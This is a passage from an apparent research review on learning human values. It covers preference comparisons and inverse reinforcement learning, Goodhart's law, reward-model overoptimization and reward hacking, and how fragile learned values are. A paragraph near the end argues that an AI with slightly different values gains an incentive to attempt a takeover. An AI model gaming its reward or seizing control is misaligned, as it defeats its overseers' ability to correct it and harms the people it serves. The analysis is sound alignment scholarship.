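*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar structure to named values. It assumes that everyone in a society roughly agrees on what sustainability or efficiency means, but that people weigh these values differently. In one example, a short route through a city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who weighs efficiency twice as heavily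 as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is less efficient.

They also proved that, in the best case, a learner can recover a linear reward with $p$ features exactly from comparisons among just $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. The proof treats each comparison as an exact number rather than a yes-or-no answer, so the limit of one bit per answer doesn't apply. If someone reports preferring one trajectory with a strength of precisely 0.731, the learner can invert the Bradley-Terry formula and find that the gap in reward is 1. With 10 features, 11 trajectories give 10 independent gaps, which is enough to solve for the 10 weights.

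People can't report their preferences that precisely, and the paper expects real datasets to need many more comparisons. In its simulation of drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, where the rewards had only three features, value functions learned from 7,000 comparisons per value ordered test trajectories correctly every time. In a harder simulation of a firefighter, where the rewards followed context-dependent rules, 10,000 comparisons per value gave over 98% accuracy. The paper didn't search for the smallest dataset that would work, so these figures don't show how much data was necessary.

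Structure over time can also help. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study agents whose rewards change, such as one that explores, then gets thirsty and looks for water, and later heads home. One of their methods looks for the reward with the fewest changes that still explains the behaviour. They tested it on an agent in a grid of 25 cells, where the agent's reward changed five times over 50 steps. On average, the method found about one of the five changes with 200,000 recorded trajectories, 3.5 with a million and all five with eight million.

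Because the method favored explanations with few changes, it missed real changes until the evidence against the simpler explanation was overwhelming. Assuming structure generally carries this risk. The learner needs less data when the assumption is true, but may settle on a simple but wrong answer when the assumption is false or data are scarce.

### Worst-case limits on agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies more abstractly how complexity affects the difficulty of alignment. In his model, $N$ agents, including humans and AI systems, have to agree about $M$ objectives. They may start with different beliefs, and they exchange messages until their estimates for every objective are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For his main results, he assumes that the agents are fully rational and have unlimited computing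 power, so any remaining difficulty comes from communication.

He proved that for some specially constructed objectives, any way of reaching agreement needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as:

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the later version of this work, concludes that once $M$ or $N$ is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid the cost.

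However, the number of bits required isn't always large. For one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula without its constants and with base-2 logarithms gives about 27,000 bits (3.3 kilobytes), roughly a page of text. The number of agents matters more. With 1,000 agents, the formula gives about 830 megabytes, because the $N^2$ term grows with the number of pairs of agents.

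Nayebi also gives an upper bound, showing that agreement is possible in time proportional to the number of states in the task. This can be a very long time, since a task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ possible states. But agreement in a realistic case may take less time, because the bound is only a maximum on the time needed.

These bounds don't describe practical learning very well, and they are little help in estimating how many comparisons it takes to teach a model to be considerate. The lower bound applies to objectives built to be hard. Practical value learning also doesn't require everyone to agree on everything within a fixed tolerance, since developers usually train on judgements from a sample of people and accept some errors. The bounds do show that a clever protocol can't eliminate the difficulty of learning a society's objectives when there are many of them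 and they are unrelated.

### Features that never vary

So far, more data has always helped, even if it was expensive. But some gaps remain however much data a learner has.

Suppose a reward has two features, helpfulness and honesty, and people compare pairs of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their choices depend on the difference in reward:

$$\theta_{\text{help}}(\phi_{\text{help}} - \phi'_{\text{help}}) + \theta_{\text{honest}}(\phi_{\text{honest}} - \phi'_{\text{honest}})$$

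If the two answers in every pair are equally honest, the second bracket is always zero. A million comparisons would then give a very accurate estimate of the weight on helpfulness but no information about the weight on honesty. The bound from Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this, because it only measures error in directions where the data vary. That error can fall almost to zero while the weight on honesty remains unknown. Soares's training set without the animatronic doll has the same gap.

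Thin coverage also causes trouble because an action that appears in very few comparisons can get an inflated reward estimate by luck, and a system that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated actions. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four actions in which such a system has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one.

Their remedy is pessimism. The system works out which weights are still plausible given the data and judges each plan by the lowest reward that any of those weights would give it. In the same four-action case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This improvement depends on the data covering at least one good option. Pessimism steers the system away from plans whose value depends heavily on the missing weight, but it doesn't teach the system what that weight is.

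A learner that chooses its own questions can do better by asking for comparisons between options that differ in ways the earlier data covered poorly. This should work for honesty if the learner represents honesty as a feature, but it won't work for anything the learner doesn't represent at all, because nothing prompts the learner to ask about it.

Complex values are harder for a dataset to cover because, with more features, one is more likely to never vary in the data. Features can also matter in combination. For example, consent changes surgery from an assault into a treatment, so a learner that only sees operations on consenting patients can't discover how much consent matters. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and a dataset could vary every feature but still leave out an important combination.

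Features that always vary together cause a related problem, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found on the Shanghai roads. Driving on faster roads there also tended to use less fuel. They simulated a driver whose weights were 0 for fuel, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for travel time. On average, their IRL algorithm estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimated weights reproduced the driver's routes, so the routes provided no evidence that the estimates were wrong.

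Now suppose the city opens a new motorway that is as comfortable as the old road but takes much more fuel to drive. Its time cost is 1 and its fuel cost is 5, compared with 2 and 1 for the old road. Under the true weights, the total cost is 0.67 for the motorway and 1.34 for the old road, so the driver would take the motorway. Under the estimated weights, the totals are about 1.2 and 1.05, so a system using them would recommend the old road. The error in the estimated weights had no effect while travel time and fuel use rose and fell together.

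### Different rewards, same behaviour

IRL has a further problem that remains even when the learner sees every possible situation. In an extreme example from Ng and Russell's early paper, a reward of zero for every action fits any behaviour perfectly, because it makes all ways of behaving equally good and therefore optimal.

Optimal behaviour also doesn't show how a person ranks the options they never take. If someone always picks $a$ when $b$ and $c$ are also available, an observer learns that $a$ is at least as good as the others but not how $b$ compares with $c$. The observer therefore can't tell which of the two the person would choose if $a$ were no longer available. Partly for this reason, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used comparisons to learn what each value means.

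Many IRL methods get around the zero reward by assuming that people act a little randomly. In maximum entropy IRL, a person is more likely to choose actions with higher long-run value but sometimes chooses others, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. If their reward were zero, they would choose every action equally often, so a regular habit is evidence that it isn't zero.

But that assumption doesn't remove every ambiguity. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way of changing rewards, now known as potential shaping, that never affects which behaviour is optimal. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

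$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones. Over a whole sequence of $T$ steps, nearly all of the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the remaining term is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the agent has no reason to switch plans.

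Suppose the woman who walks to a café each morning can take the high street, which leads to the café, or the river path, which leads to a park. One explanation for her choice is that she gets a reward of 2 for being in the café. Another is that she gets a reward of 2 for walking along the high street and doesn't care where she ends up. Potential shaping turns the first explanation into the second. With no discounting, giving the café a potential of 2 and everywhere else a potential of zero adds 2 to the reward for walking along the high street and subtracts 2 from the reward for being in the café.

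Both explanations give the high street a total of 2 and the river path a total of 0. If she chooses randomly in the way that maximum entropy IRL assumes, both also imply that she takes the high street on 88% of mornings and slips into taking the river path on the other 12%. No amount of watching her would therefore give an observer evidence for one explanation over the other.

Then the café moves to the end of the river path, and the park entrance moves to the end of the high street:

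| Route | Total if she values the café | Total if she values the high street |
|---|---|---|
| High street, before the move | 2 | 2 |
| River path, before the move | 0 | 0 |
| High street, after the move | 0 | 2 |
| River path, after the move | 2 | 0 |

A machine that had settled on the wrong explanation would now send her down the high street, away from her coffee.

The mistake comes from recording the bonus of 2 as a reward for an action in a particular place, which builds the old layout of the town into the reward. The shaping itself causes no mistake if the machine instead records the bonus as a reward for *arriving at the café*, because the bonus then moves with the café and the machine still gives good advice. The same problem can occur whenever a learner describes rewards in terms of states and actions and leaves out what the actions lead to.

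Shehab and colleagues use a formula that gives all the rewards of this kind that fit a maximum entropy agent's behaviour:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

The term $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and $\nu$ can be any function of the state and time that is zero at the end. In their grid, with 25 cells, five actions and 50 steps, a reward that can change at every step consists of 6,250 numbers. An observer who knew the exact probability of every action could still choose 1,250 of them freely. Recording more trajectories would improve the estimates of the probabilities but wouldn't reduce the number of free choices.

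### What a second environment adds

In the café example, an observer could solve this by continuing to watch after the café moves. If the woman switches to the river path, she was after the café. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved a general version of this for maximum entropy agents. An observer who sees an agent with the same reward in two environments that are different enough can recover the reward except for an added constant. The constant makes no difference as long as every plan lasts equally long.

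The environments have to differ in the right way. If the woman moved to a town where the high street also led to a café and the river path to a park, we would learn nothing new from her choices there.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that the same environment can also be enough if the observer sees the agent act under two different discount factors. Suppose the woman becomes less patient and cares only half as much about a reward one step later. If she values the café, the pull of the high street falls from 2 to 1, and she should take it on 73% of mornings. If she values the street itself, her reward comes immediately, so she should still take it on 88%. The observer can therefore tell the two rewards apart by how often she takes the high street after she becomes less patient.

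These results are encouraging, but they require more than a typical dataset contains. The observer has to know how each environment works and, for the result about patience, both discount factors. The person's reward has to stay the same throughout, and their mistakes have to be random in the assumed way, although real people also make systematic ones. People travel and change jobs, so an observer can easily see someone in a new environment. It is less clear how an observer could see the same person with two known levels of patience.

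Assumptions about the reward's structure can sometimes substitute for a second environment. In another experiment, Shehab and colleagues used behaviour in the open grid alone to find a reward built from as few features as possible. They then used that reward in grids with barriers and in grids with cells where the agent tended to get stuck. The resulting behaviour was close to optimal in both, and better than with two earlier methods. But the assumption was correct in this experiment, because the true reward was built from only two features, one for home and one for water. The same assumption wouldn't have helped with the café, since both explanations there use a single feature.

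An observer doesn't always need to recover the reward exactly. In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data the same, and which would make no difference to each use of the reward. Data are good enough for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also makes no difference to that use. Watching the woman before the café moves is enough to predict her walks in the same town, because both explanations make the same predictions, but it isn't enough to advise her after the move.

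The kind of evidence therefore matters as well as the amount. If a machine can ask the woman whether she would rather take the high street to the park or the river path to the café, one honest answer could settle what years of observation could not, because questions like this can describe situations that have never happened. However, someone has to think of the right question, and her answers about imaginary walks may not match what she would do.

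All of these ambiguities can arise with simple values. The café reward contains one non-zero number, yet an observer can't distinguish it from the street reward by watching her in one town. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because the two rewards are equally simple. A learner could in principle recover a reward with 1,000 features, given enough comparisons that vary all the features independently. More complex values require more questions and create more places where the data can have gaps, but ambiguity about what a person's behaviour is *for* affects simple rewards as much as complex ones.

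## Fragility: what small errors in learned values cost

A machine that learns people's values will probably get some of them slightly wrong, because its data are limited, leave out a feature, or fit two explanations equally well. How much these errors matter depends on what happens when a powerful system acts on them.

Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that small errors in learned values could eliminate almost everything worth having. He claimed that any future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He was fine with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thought such a future would only come about if something valued it and worked to create it.

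In Yudkowsky's examples, a mind has almost all human values but lacks one. A mind with no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cares about the feelings people enjoy, but not about what those feelings refer to, might feel that it had helped a friend without ever doing so. A mind that places no value on subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether this last case was possible.

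Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because it can explore as a means to something else without wanting novelty for its own sake. Suppose a machine's goal is to hear the best possible song. It has a reason to sample new songs while it might still find a better one. Once more searching isn't worthwhile, it will play the best song it has found over and over, whereas people keep wanting new songs.

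The essay claims only that *some* single omissions would destroy nearly all value. It doesn't argue for this in full, since Yudkowsky says the defence relies on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. The essay therefore supports its claim mainly with examples, each of which deletes an entire value.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky claims more broadly that the value an AI creates falls off rapidly as its specification of value mutates. He imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that an AI with 950 of the correct bytes might create 0% of the possible value instead of 95%. His example is again an AI that understands everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to live it. The example supports the claim that losing the wrong 50 bytes could be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often a mutation would hit those bytes or whether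 a learner's mistakes would resemble missing bytes.

### Fragility without complexity

The length of a description doesn't determine how well it tolerates errors. An uncompressed photograph may take up several megabytes, but changing 50 of its bytes alters only a few pixels. A door code may have only four digits, but one wrong digit is enough to keep the door locked.

The same is true of values. Suppose a machine has 12 units of resources to divide among four goods, and its proxy objective (the measurable goal that it optimizes in place of the intended one) leaves out the fourth. With the right objective, it would give each good 3 units. With the proxy, it gives 4 units to each of the first three and none to the last. If the true value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, it falls from:

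$$4\sqrt{3} \approx 6.93 \quad \text{to} \quad 3\sqrt{4} + \sqrt{0} = 6.00$$

That is a loss of 13%. If the true value is the product of the amounts, it falls from $3^4 = 81$ to $4^3 \times 0 = 0$. The difference comes from whether plenty of one good can make up for having none of another, not from complexity, since both rules are equally short.

The kind of error matters too. Suppose the proxy includes the fourth good but gives it half the correct weight. For the product, this means taking the square root of the fourth amount before multiplying:

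| How the goods combine | Correct objective | Fourth good at half weight | Fourth good left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of square roots | 6.93 | 6.73 | 6.00 |
| Product | 81 | 69.1 | 0 |

If value is the product of different goods, halving the weight on one good reduces the value by 15%, while leaving that good out reduces it to zero. A machine that cares too little about consciousness might therefore be much less dangerous than one that doesn't care about it at all.

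Adding more goods makes the description of value longer, but it can reduce the loss from omitting one. If value is a sum of square roots over 1,000 goods, leaving one out loses about 0.05%. If every good is essential, however, a longer list is more dangerous because the learner is more likely to miss one. If a learner has an independent 99% chance of including each essential good, it includes all of them about 90% of the time when there are 10, about 37% of the time when there are 100, and less than 1% of the time when there are 500. Complexity therefore makes fragility worse when values contain many parts that nothing else can replace. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that there are at least a few such parts, but nobody has counted them.

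### Optimizing a proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omitting something a person values is bound to do serious damage. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ goes up whenever any attribute increases. A constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ limits which states are possible, so a robot eventually has to trade some attributes off against others. The person gives the robot a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

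If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, which would raise its score.

This isn't always terrible, as the plain sum in the table illustrates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing any fixed proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, and for every utility level, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Compactness here roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. They also proved that without compactness there is no such guarantee.

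Diminishing returns are one common reason the condition holds. As the robot puts more resources into the attributes it knows about, each extra unit does less good, while the sacrifices elsewhere continue. The loss also depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. In the square-root example, the fourth good can't go below zero, which limits the loss to 13%, but something like public trust might have no such lower limit.

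Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the first two start at 1 each and the last two at 7 each, and the system gradually trades one pair for the other:

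| | At the start | Partway | Fully optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue and engagement quality, each | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True utility | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The system does a lot of good at first because revenue and engagement start out unusually low. Designers who evaluated it partway through would conclude that the proxy worked well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their version of the example, and true utility eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

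### When a proxy stops tracking value

A learned proxy might include every important value but measure some of them inaccurately. The usual worry is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one version, extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks true value in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. For example, a bus company might judge its routes by how often the buses run on time. Among ordinary routes, the punctual ones are usually well run, but buses would be even more punctual if they never stopped for passengers.

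In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether this could justify the fragility claim in general. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the true one over a limited range of options, but the correlation may break down over the much larger range that a very powerful optimizer searches. If it does, the highest possible score under the wrong function is no evidence of an option's true value, so the top-scoring option is, in expectation, about as good as one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

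Statistics can supply part of that account. Suppose each option's score $S$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $X$. If the two are independent and both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the expected true value of an option with score $s$ is:

$$E[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, s$$

Here $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the spreads of true value and error. If they are equal, an option with a score of 10 has an expected value of 5. Half of the apparent gain is error, but searching harder still produces better results. Even if the spread of the error is three times that of true value, a tenth of the gain is real. Small errors of this kind waste effort but don't make the outcome worthless.

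However, errors that follow a bell curve are almost never very large, while errors that follow other distributions sometimes are. Suppose essays have a true quality between 0 and 10, and a grading program has a bug that gives a score of 1,000 to one essay in a million, whatever its quality. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 100 essays has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a bugged one, and otherwise gets a good essay. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 10 million will almost certainly get a bugged one of ordinary quality, which is worse than what the smaller search usually finds.

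Errors that are occasionally enormous are called heavy-tailed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a classification in which Goodhart's law is benign when true value has heavier tails than the error, because more optimization still helps. As the error's tails get heavier relative to those of true value, more optimization stops helping (weak Goodhart) and eventually makes things worse (strong Goodhart).

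Earlier results of this kind assumed that the error is independent of the true value. This is unlikely for human values, because a reward model may well make its biggest mistakes on answers that look excellent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence between the error and the true value doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. They also constructed a case in which overoptimization occurs with a light-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error.

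The size of a typical error is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A learner could be almost perfect on average and still have rare, enormous errors that a strong search would find. Omitting a value can have a similar effect. If a machine places no value on consciousness, a huge range of futures without conscious beings will score very well but have almost no true value.

### Reward models under pressure

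In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured overoptimization in the reward models that developers use to train language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could check the true score of any answer. They then trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements and optimized a language model's answers against the proxies.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, which is zero if both give the same answers with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. When a system generates $n$ answers and picks the one with the highest score, the divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. This limit is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

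True reward rose at first, roughly with the square root of the divergence $K$, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For the method of picking the best of $n$, they fitted the curve:

$$R = \sqrt{K}\,(\alpha - \beta\sqrt{K})$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls to zero at a divergence of 16, or the best of about 24 million answers.

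This was the first careful measurement of an effect that the fragility argument predicts, but it is only moderate evidence for the argument. A proxy with small errors produced real improvements over a wide range before it did any harm, and the gold model was a neural network whose judgements may be easier or harder to imitate than people's.

Developers have some ways to delay the decline. Gao and colleagues found that retraining the reward model with fresh feedback slows overoptimization, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the gains shrink with each round. Developers can also train several reward models and be cautious about answers on which the models disagree, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends as a practical direction.

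Collecting more comparisons at the start also helps, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement in true reward, $\Delta$:

$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to any given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most about $3.3\sigma$. A thousand times as many comparisons raise that ceiling by only about half, to about $4.9\sigma$. With 10,000 comparisons, the formula suggests stopping at a divergence of about 5.3, because the ceiling stops rising there and further optimization only adds risk.

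They then tested the general form of this law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Progress is so slow in the theoretical model partly because the model treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, so a comparison gives the learner no information about other answers. A learner with the relevant features can generalize much further, but it then depends on those features being right.

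Optimizing a badly chosen proxy can fail to improve the true reward even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Training increased the surface features as far as the limit on answer length allowed. The model didn't get worse at legal reasoning, but nearly all of the rise in its proxy score reflected no real improvement.

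Developers usually guard against such failures by penalizing divergence from the original model. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an answer's score is inflated by more than $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1, and the inflation is unrelated to the answer's quality. A model could give answers inflated by more than 1,000 1% of the time and otherwise behave almost as before, which would raise its average score by about 20 at a divergence of only 0.08. If it instead gave answers inflated by more than 100,000 0.1% of the time, its average score would rise by about 200 at a divergence of only 0.015. The second model stays closer to the original and its score rises ten times as much, but neither model gives better answers. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed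 to have light-tailed errors, so the result is more relevant to future systems than to current ones.

### From wasted effort to catastrophe

Most known cases of overoptimization are harmless. A model writes answers that are too long or too flattering, someone notices, and the developers change the reward. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows from these cases only if something makes the loss enormous.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that capability does this. They study systems that pursue a fixed objective about how the world turns out, and prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable one tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe. A system that acts at random mostly leaves the world as it was, while a very competent one can rearrange it to suit an objective that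 people don't share. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes, much as the content recommender does the most good partway through.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, defines how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. It compares the outcome with two reference points. One is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. The other, called orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Orthogonal value is usually far lower, because people have spent centuries altering the world to suit themselves. A world rearranged without regard to what people want would lose its farms, hospitals, and everything else people built on purpose. On this definition, a catastrophe undoes existing benefits, so it is much worse than a failure to provide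 new ones.

This makes the extremal Goodhart argument's conclusion more concrete. If the outcome a strong optimizer ranks highest is about as good for people as a random one, they should expect roughly the orthogonal value. But the proof applies to systems with a fixed objective about outcomes, and Carlsmith doubts that all sophisticated agents will have goals of that form. An AI might also follow rules about how to act, such as not deceiving anyone, which would rule out some of the most destructive routes to a high score.

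### Noticing errors in time

Grace has two main doubts about the fragility argument. Her comparison with faces suggests that she expects a learned model of human flourishing to be much closer to the truth than a handwritten one that omits boredom or consciousness. She also thinks that even a handwritten description might be quite good if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it, instead of one writer spending an hour imagining what could go wrong.

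This is a strong objection to the idea that a *typical* error would resemble Yudkowsky's examples, but it's less convincing when applied to heavy optimization. A system that generates faces is trained to produce images like those in its training data, so most of its output looks normal. A system that searches every possible image for the one a face recognizer scores highest can end up with an unusual image that fools the recognizer. The reward models that Gao and colleagues tested also learned from examples and had no obvious omissions, but optimizing hard enough against them still made the answers worse. The analogy with faces therefore works best for systems that imitate good behaviour or search only moderately hard.

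Grace also thinks the harm from imperfect alignment depends on how quickly AI gains influence. If an AI suddenly took over the world and kept its values forever, imperfect alignment would be a big problem, though she doesn't think it would obviously destroy all value. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying them, change their roles and build new ones. The result then depends on how quickly people correct errors relative to that growth in influence. She notes that the world already contains many powerful processes that aren't aligned with broad human values, including corporations and political competition, and that laws and social pressure partly restrain them. She finds this situation fairly alarming too, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would be worse.

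Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some formal support for correcting errors over time. In one version, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee that the person ends up better off, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it only gives up one thing to get more of another. The person then builds each proxy from the attributes they care about most *at the margin*, usually the ones in short supply. As long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step makes the person better off.

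If the four goods in the 12-unit example start with 1, 2, 4 and 5 units, their value, the sum of the square roots, is 6.65. If the person leaves the fourth good out of the proxy because they have plenty of it, and never updates the proxy, the robot eventually leaves them with 4, 4, 4 and 0. The value falls to 6.00, so they would have been better off without the robot. If they instead stop the robot after it has moved one unit from the fourth good to the first, they have 2, 2, 4 and 4, worth 6.83. They can then give it a new proxy containing only the first two goods. Continuing to stop the robot and update the proxy takes them to 3 of each, worth 6.93, although no proxy included all four goods.

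The model also includes a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. This prevents the losses even without updates, and adding updates leads to the best possible state. But keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is very difficult in practice.

These results show that a proxy doesn't need to be complete if someone can keep revising it. That person still needs to notice which goods are running low, including those that are hard to measure. A recommender could reduce community well-being for years before anyone had good evidence of it. The robot also has to let people change its objective, which requires corrigibility.

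### Small differences between people

Carlsmith states fragility more exactly, as the claim that if two agents' values still differ slightly after reflection, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will usually be worth little to the other. Whether people with slightly different starting points would reach the same values after reflection is a separate question. They might all converge, in which case fragility would cause no conflict between them, or they might end up with different values but still be quite happy in each other's ideal futures.

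Some pairs of values aren't fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied by the work of one that wants as many as possible, though the reverse isn't true. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be satisfied with a universe full of paperclips or rocks. If an AI puts even a little weight on what people want, and people can get most of what they want from a small share of the available resources, they might also do well in a future that the AI shapes mainly for its own purposes. This is much harder to achieve if people always want more resources.

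Carlsmith also thinks that the claim depends on fairly extreme optimization. A paperclip maximizer is a misleading example, because its values are nothing like ours, and even a mild pursuit of paperclips does nothing for people. A more realistic case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what honesty means. It would behave much like an AI with the correct idea, except in unusual situations or when it pushed its idea of honesty very far. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far it would have to push.

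Having several powerful AIs instead of one doesn't obviously solve the problem. If one wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they might divide the universe among themselves and leave nothing that people value. Some of Carlsmith's readers suspect that competition and compromise would produce a better result, but he hasn't found a convincing explanation of how.

Fragility can also affect how an AI treats people before it has much power. If its values differ slightly from ours, a future that people optimize intensely might be worthless by its values, just as its ideal future would be worthless by ours, so it would have more to gain from a risky attempt to take control. Carlsmith argues that this added incentive matters mainly when a takeover would be difficult, because if it were very easy, even an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a human-run future might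 take over to get the remaining 1%.

The extremal Goodhart argument isn't limited to machines. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarizes part of what Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book on superintelligence, that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Evolution shaped people too, and they disagree about some of the values in Yudkowsky's examples. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful lives inside a simulation. If losing boredom or contact with reality would destroy all value, then by Yudkowsky's standards these friends are as dangerous as paperclip maximizers, unless they would change their minds on reflection.

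Moral theories that agree about everyday life can also recommend very different futures. Someone who wants to maximize happiness and someone who only wants to minimize suffering will both give to charity and oppose cruelty. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people should trust only themselves with the future, and perhaps only their present selves, since even reading a book could change their values slightly.

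Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he expects many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But if small differences between people aren't disastrous, anyone making the fragility argument needs to explain why small differences between people and AIs would be. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which AIs lack, but nobody has demonstrated that these similarities are enough to avoid extremal Goodhart.

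He suggests that much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent gains total power and then optimizes as hard as it can. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and shared institutions stop any one of them from deciding everything. One reader of his essay argues that if adding agents with different values always left everyone else worse off, each new generation would be a disaster for the people already alive, which few people believe. The comparison is limited because a newborn child doesn't arrive with vastly more power than everyone else. Mistakes that would be disastrous in a value learner that controlled the whole future could be tolerable in one that other people and institutions can restrain.

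## Coherence: whether one person's preferences fit together

The fragility argument assumes that a person's preferences are coherent, so that a single utility function can represent them. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the exact conditions preferences must meet for such a function to exist.

Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of a safe rescue and a 30% chance of death. An outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery. The theorem has four axioms:

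1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
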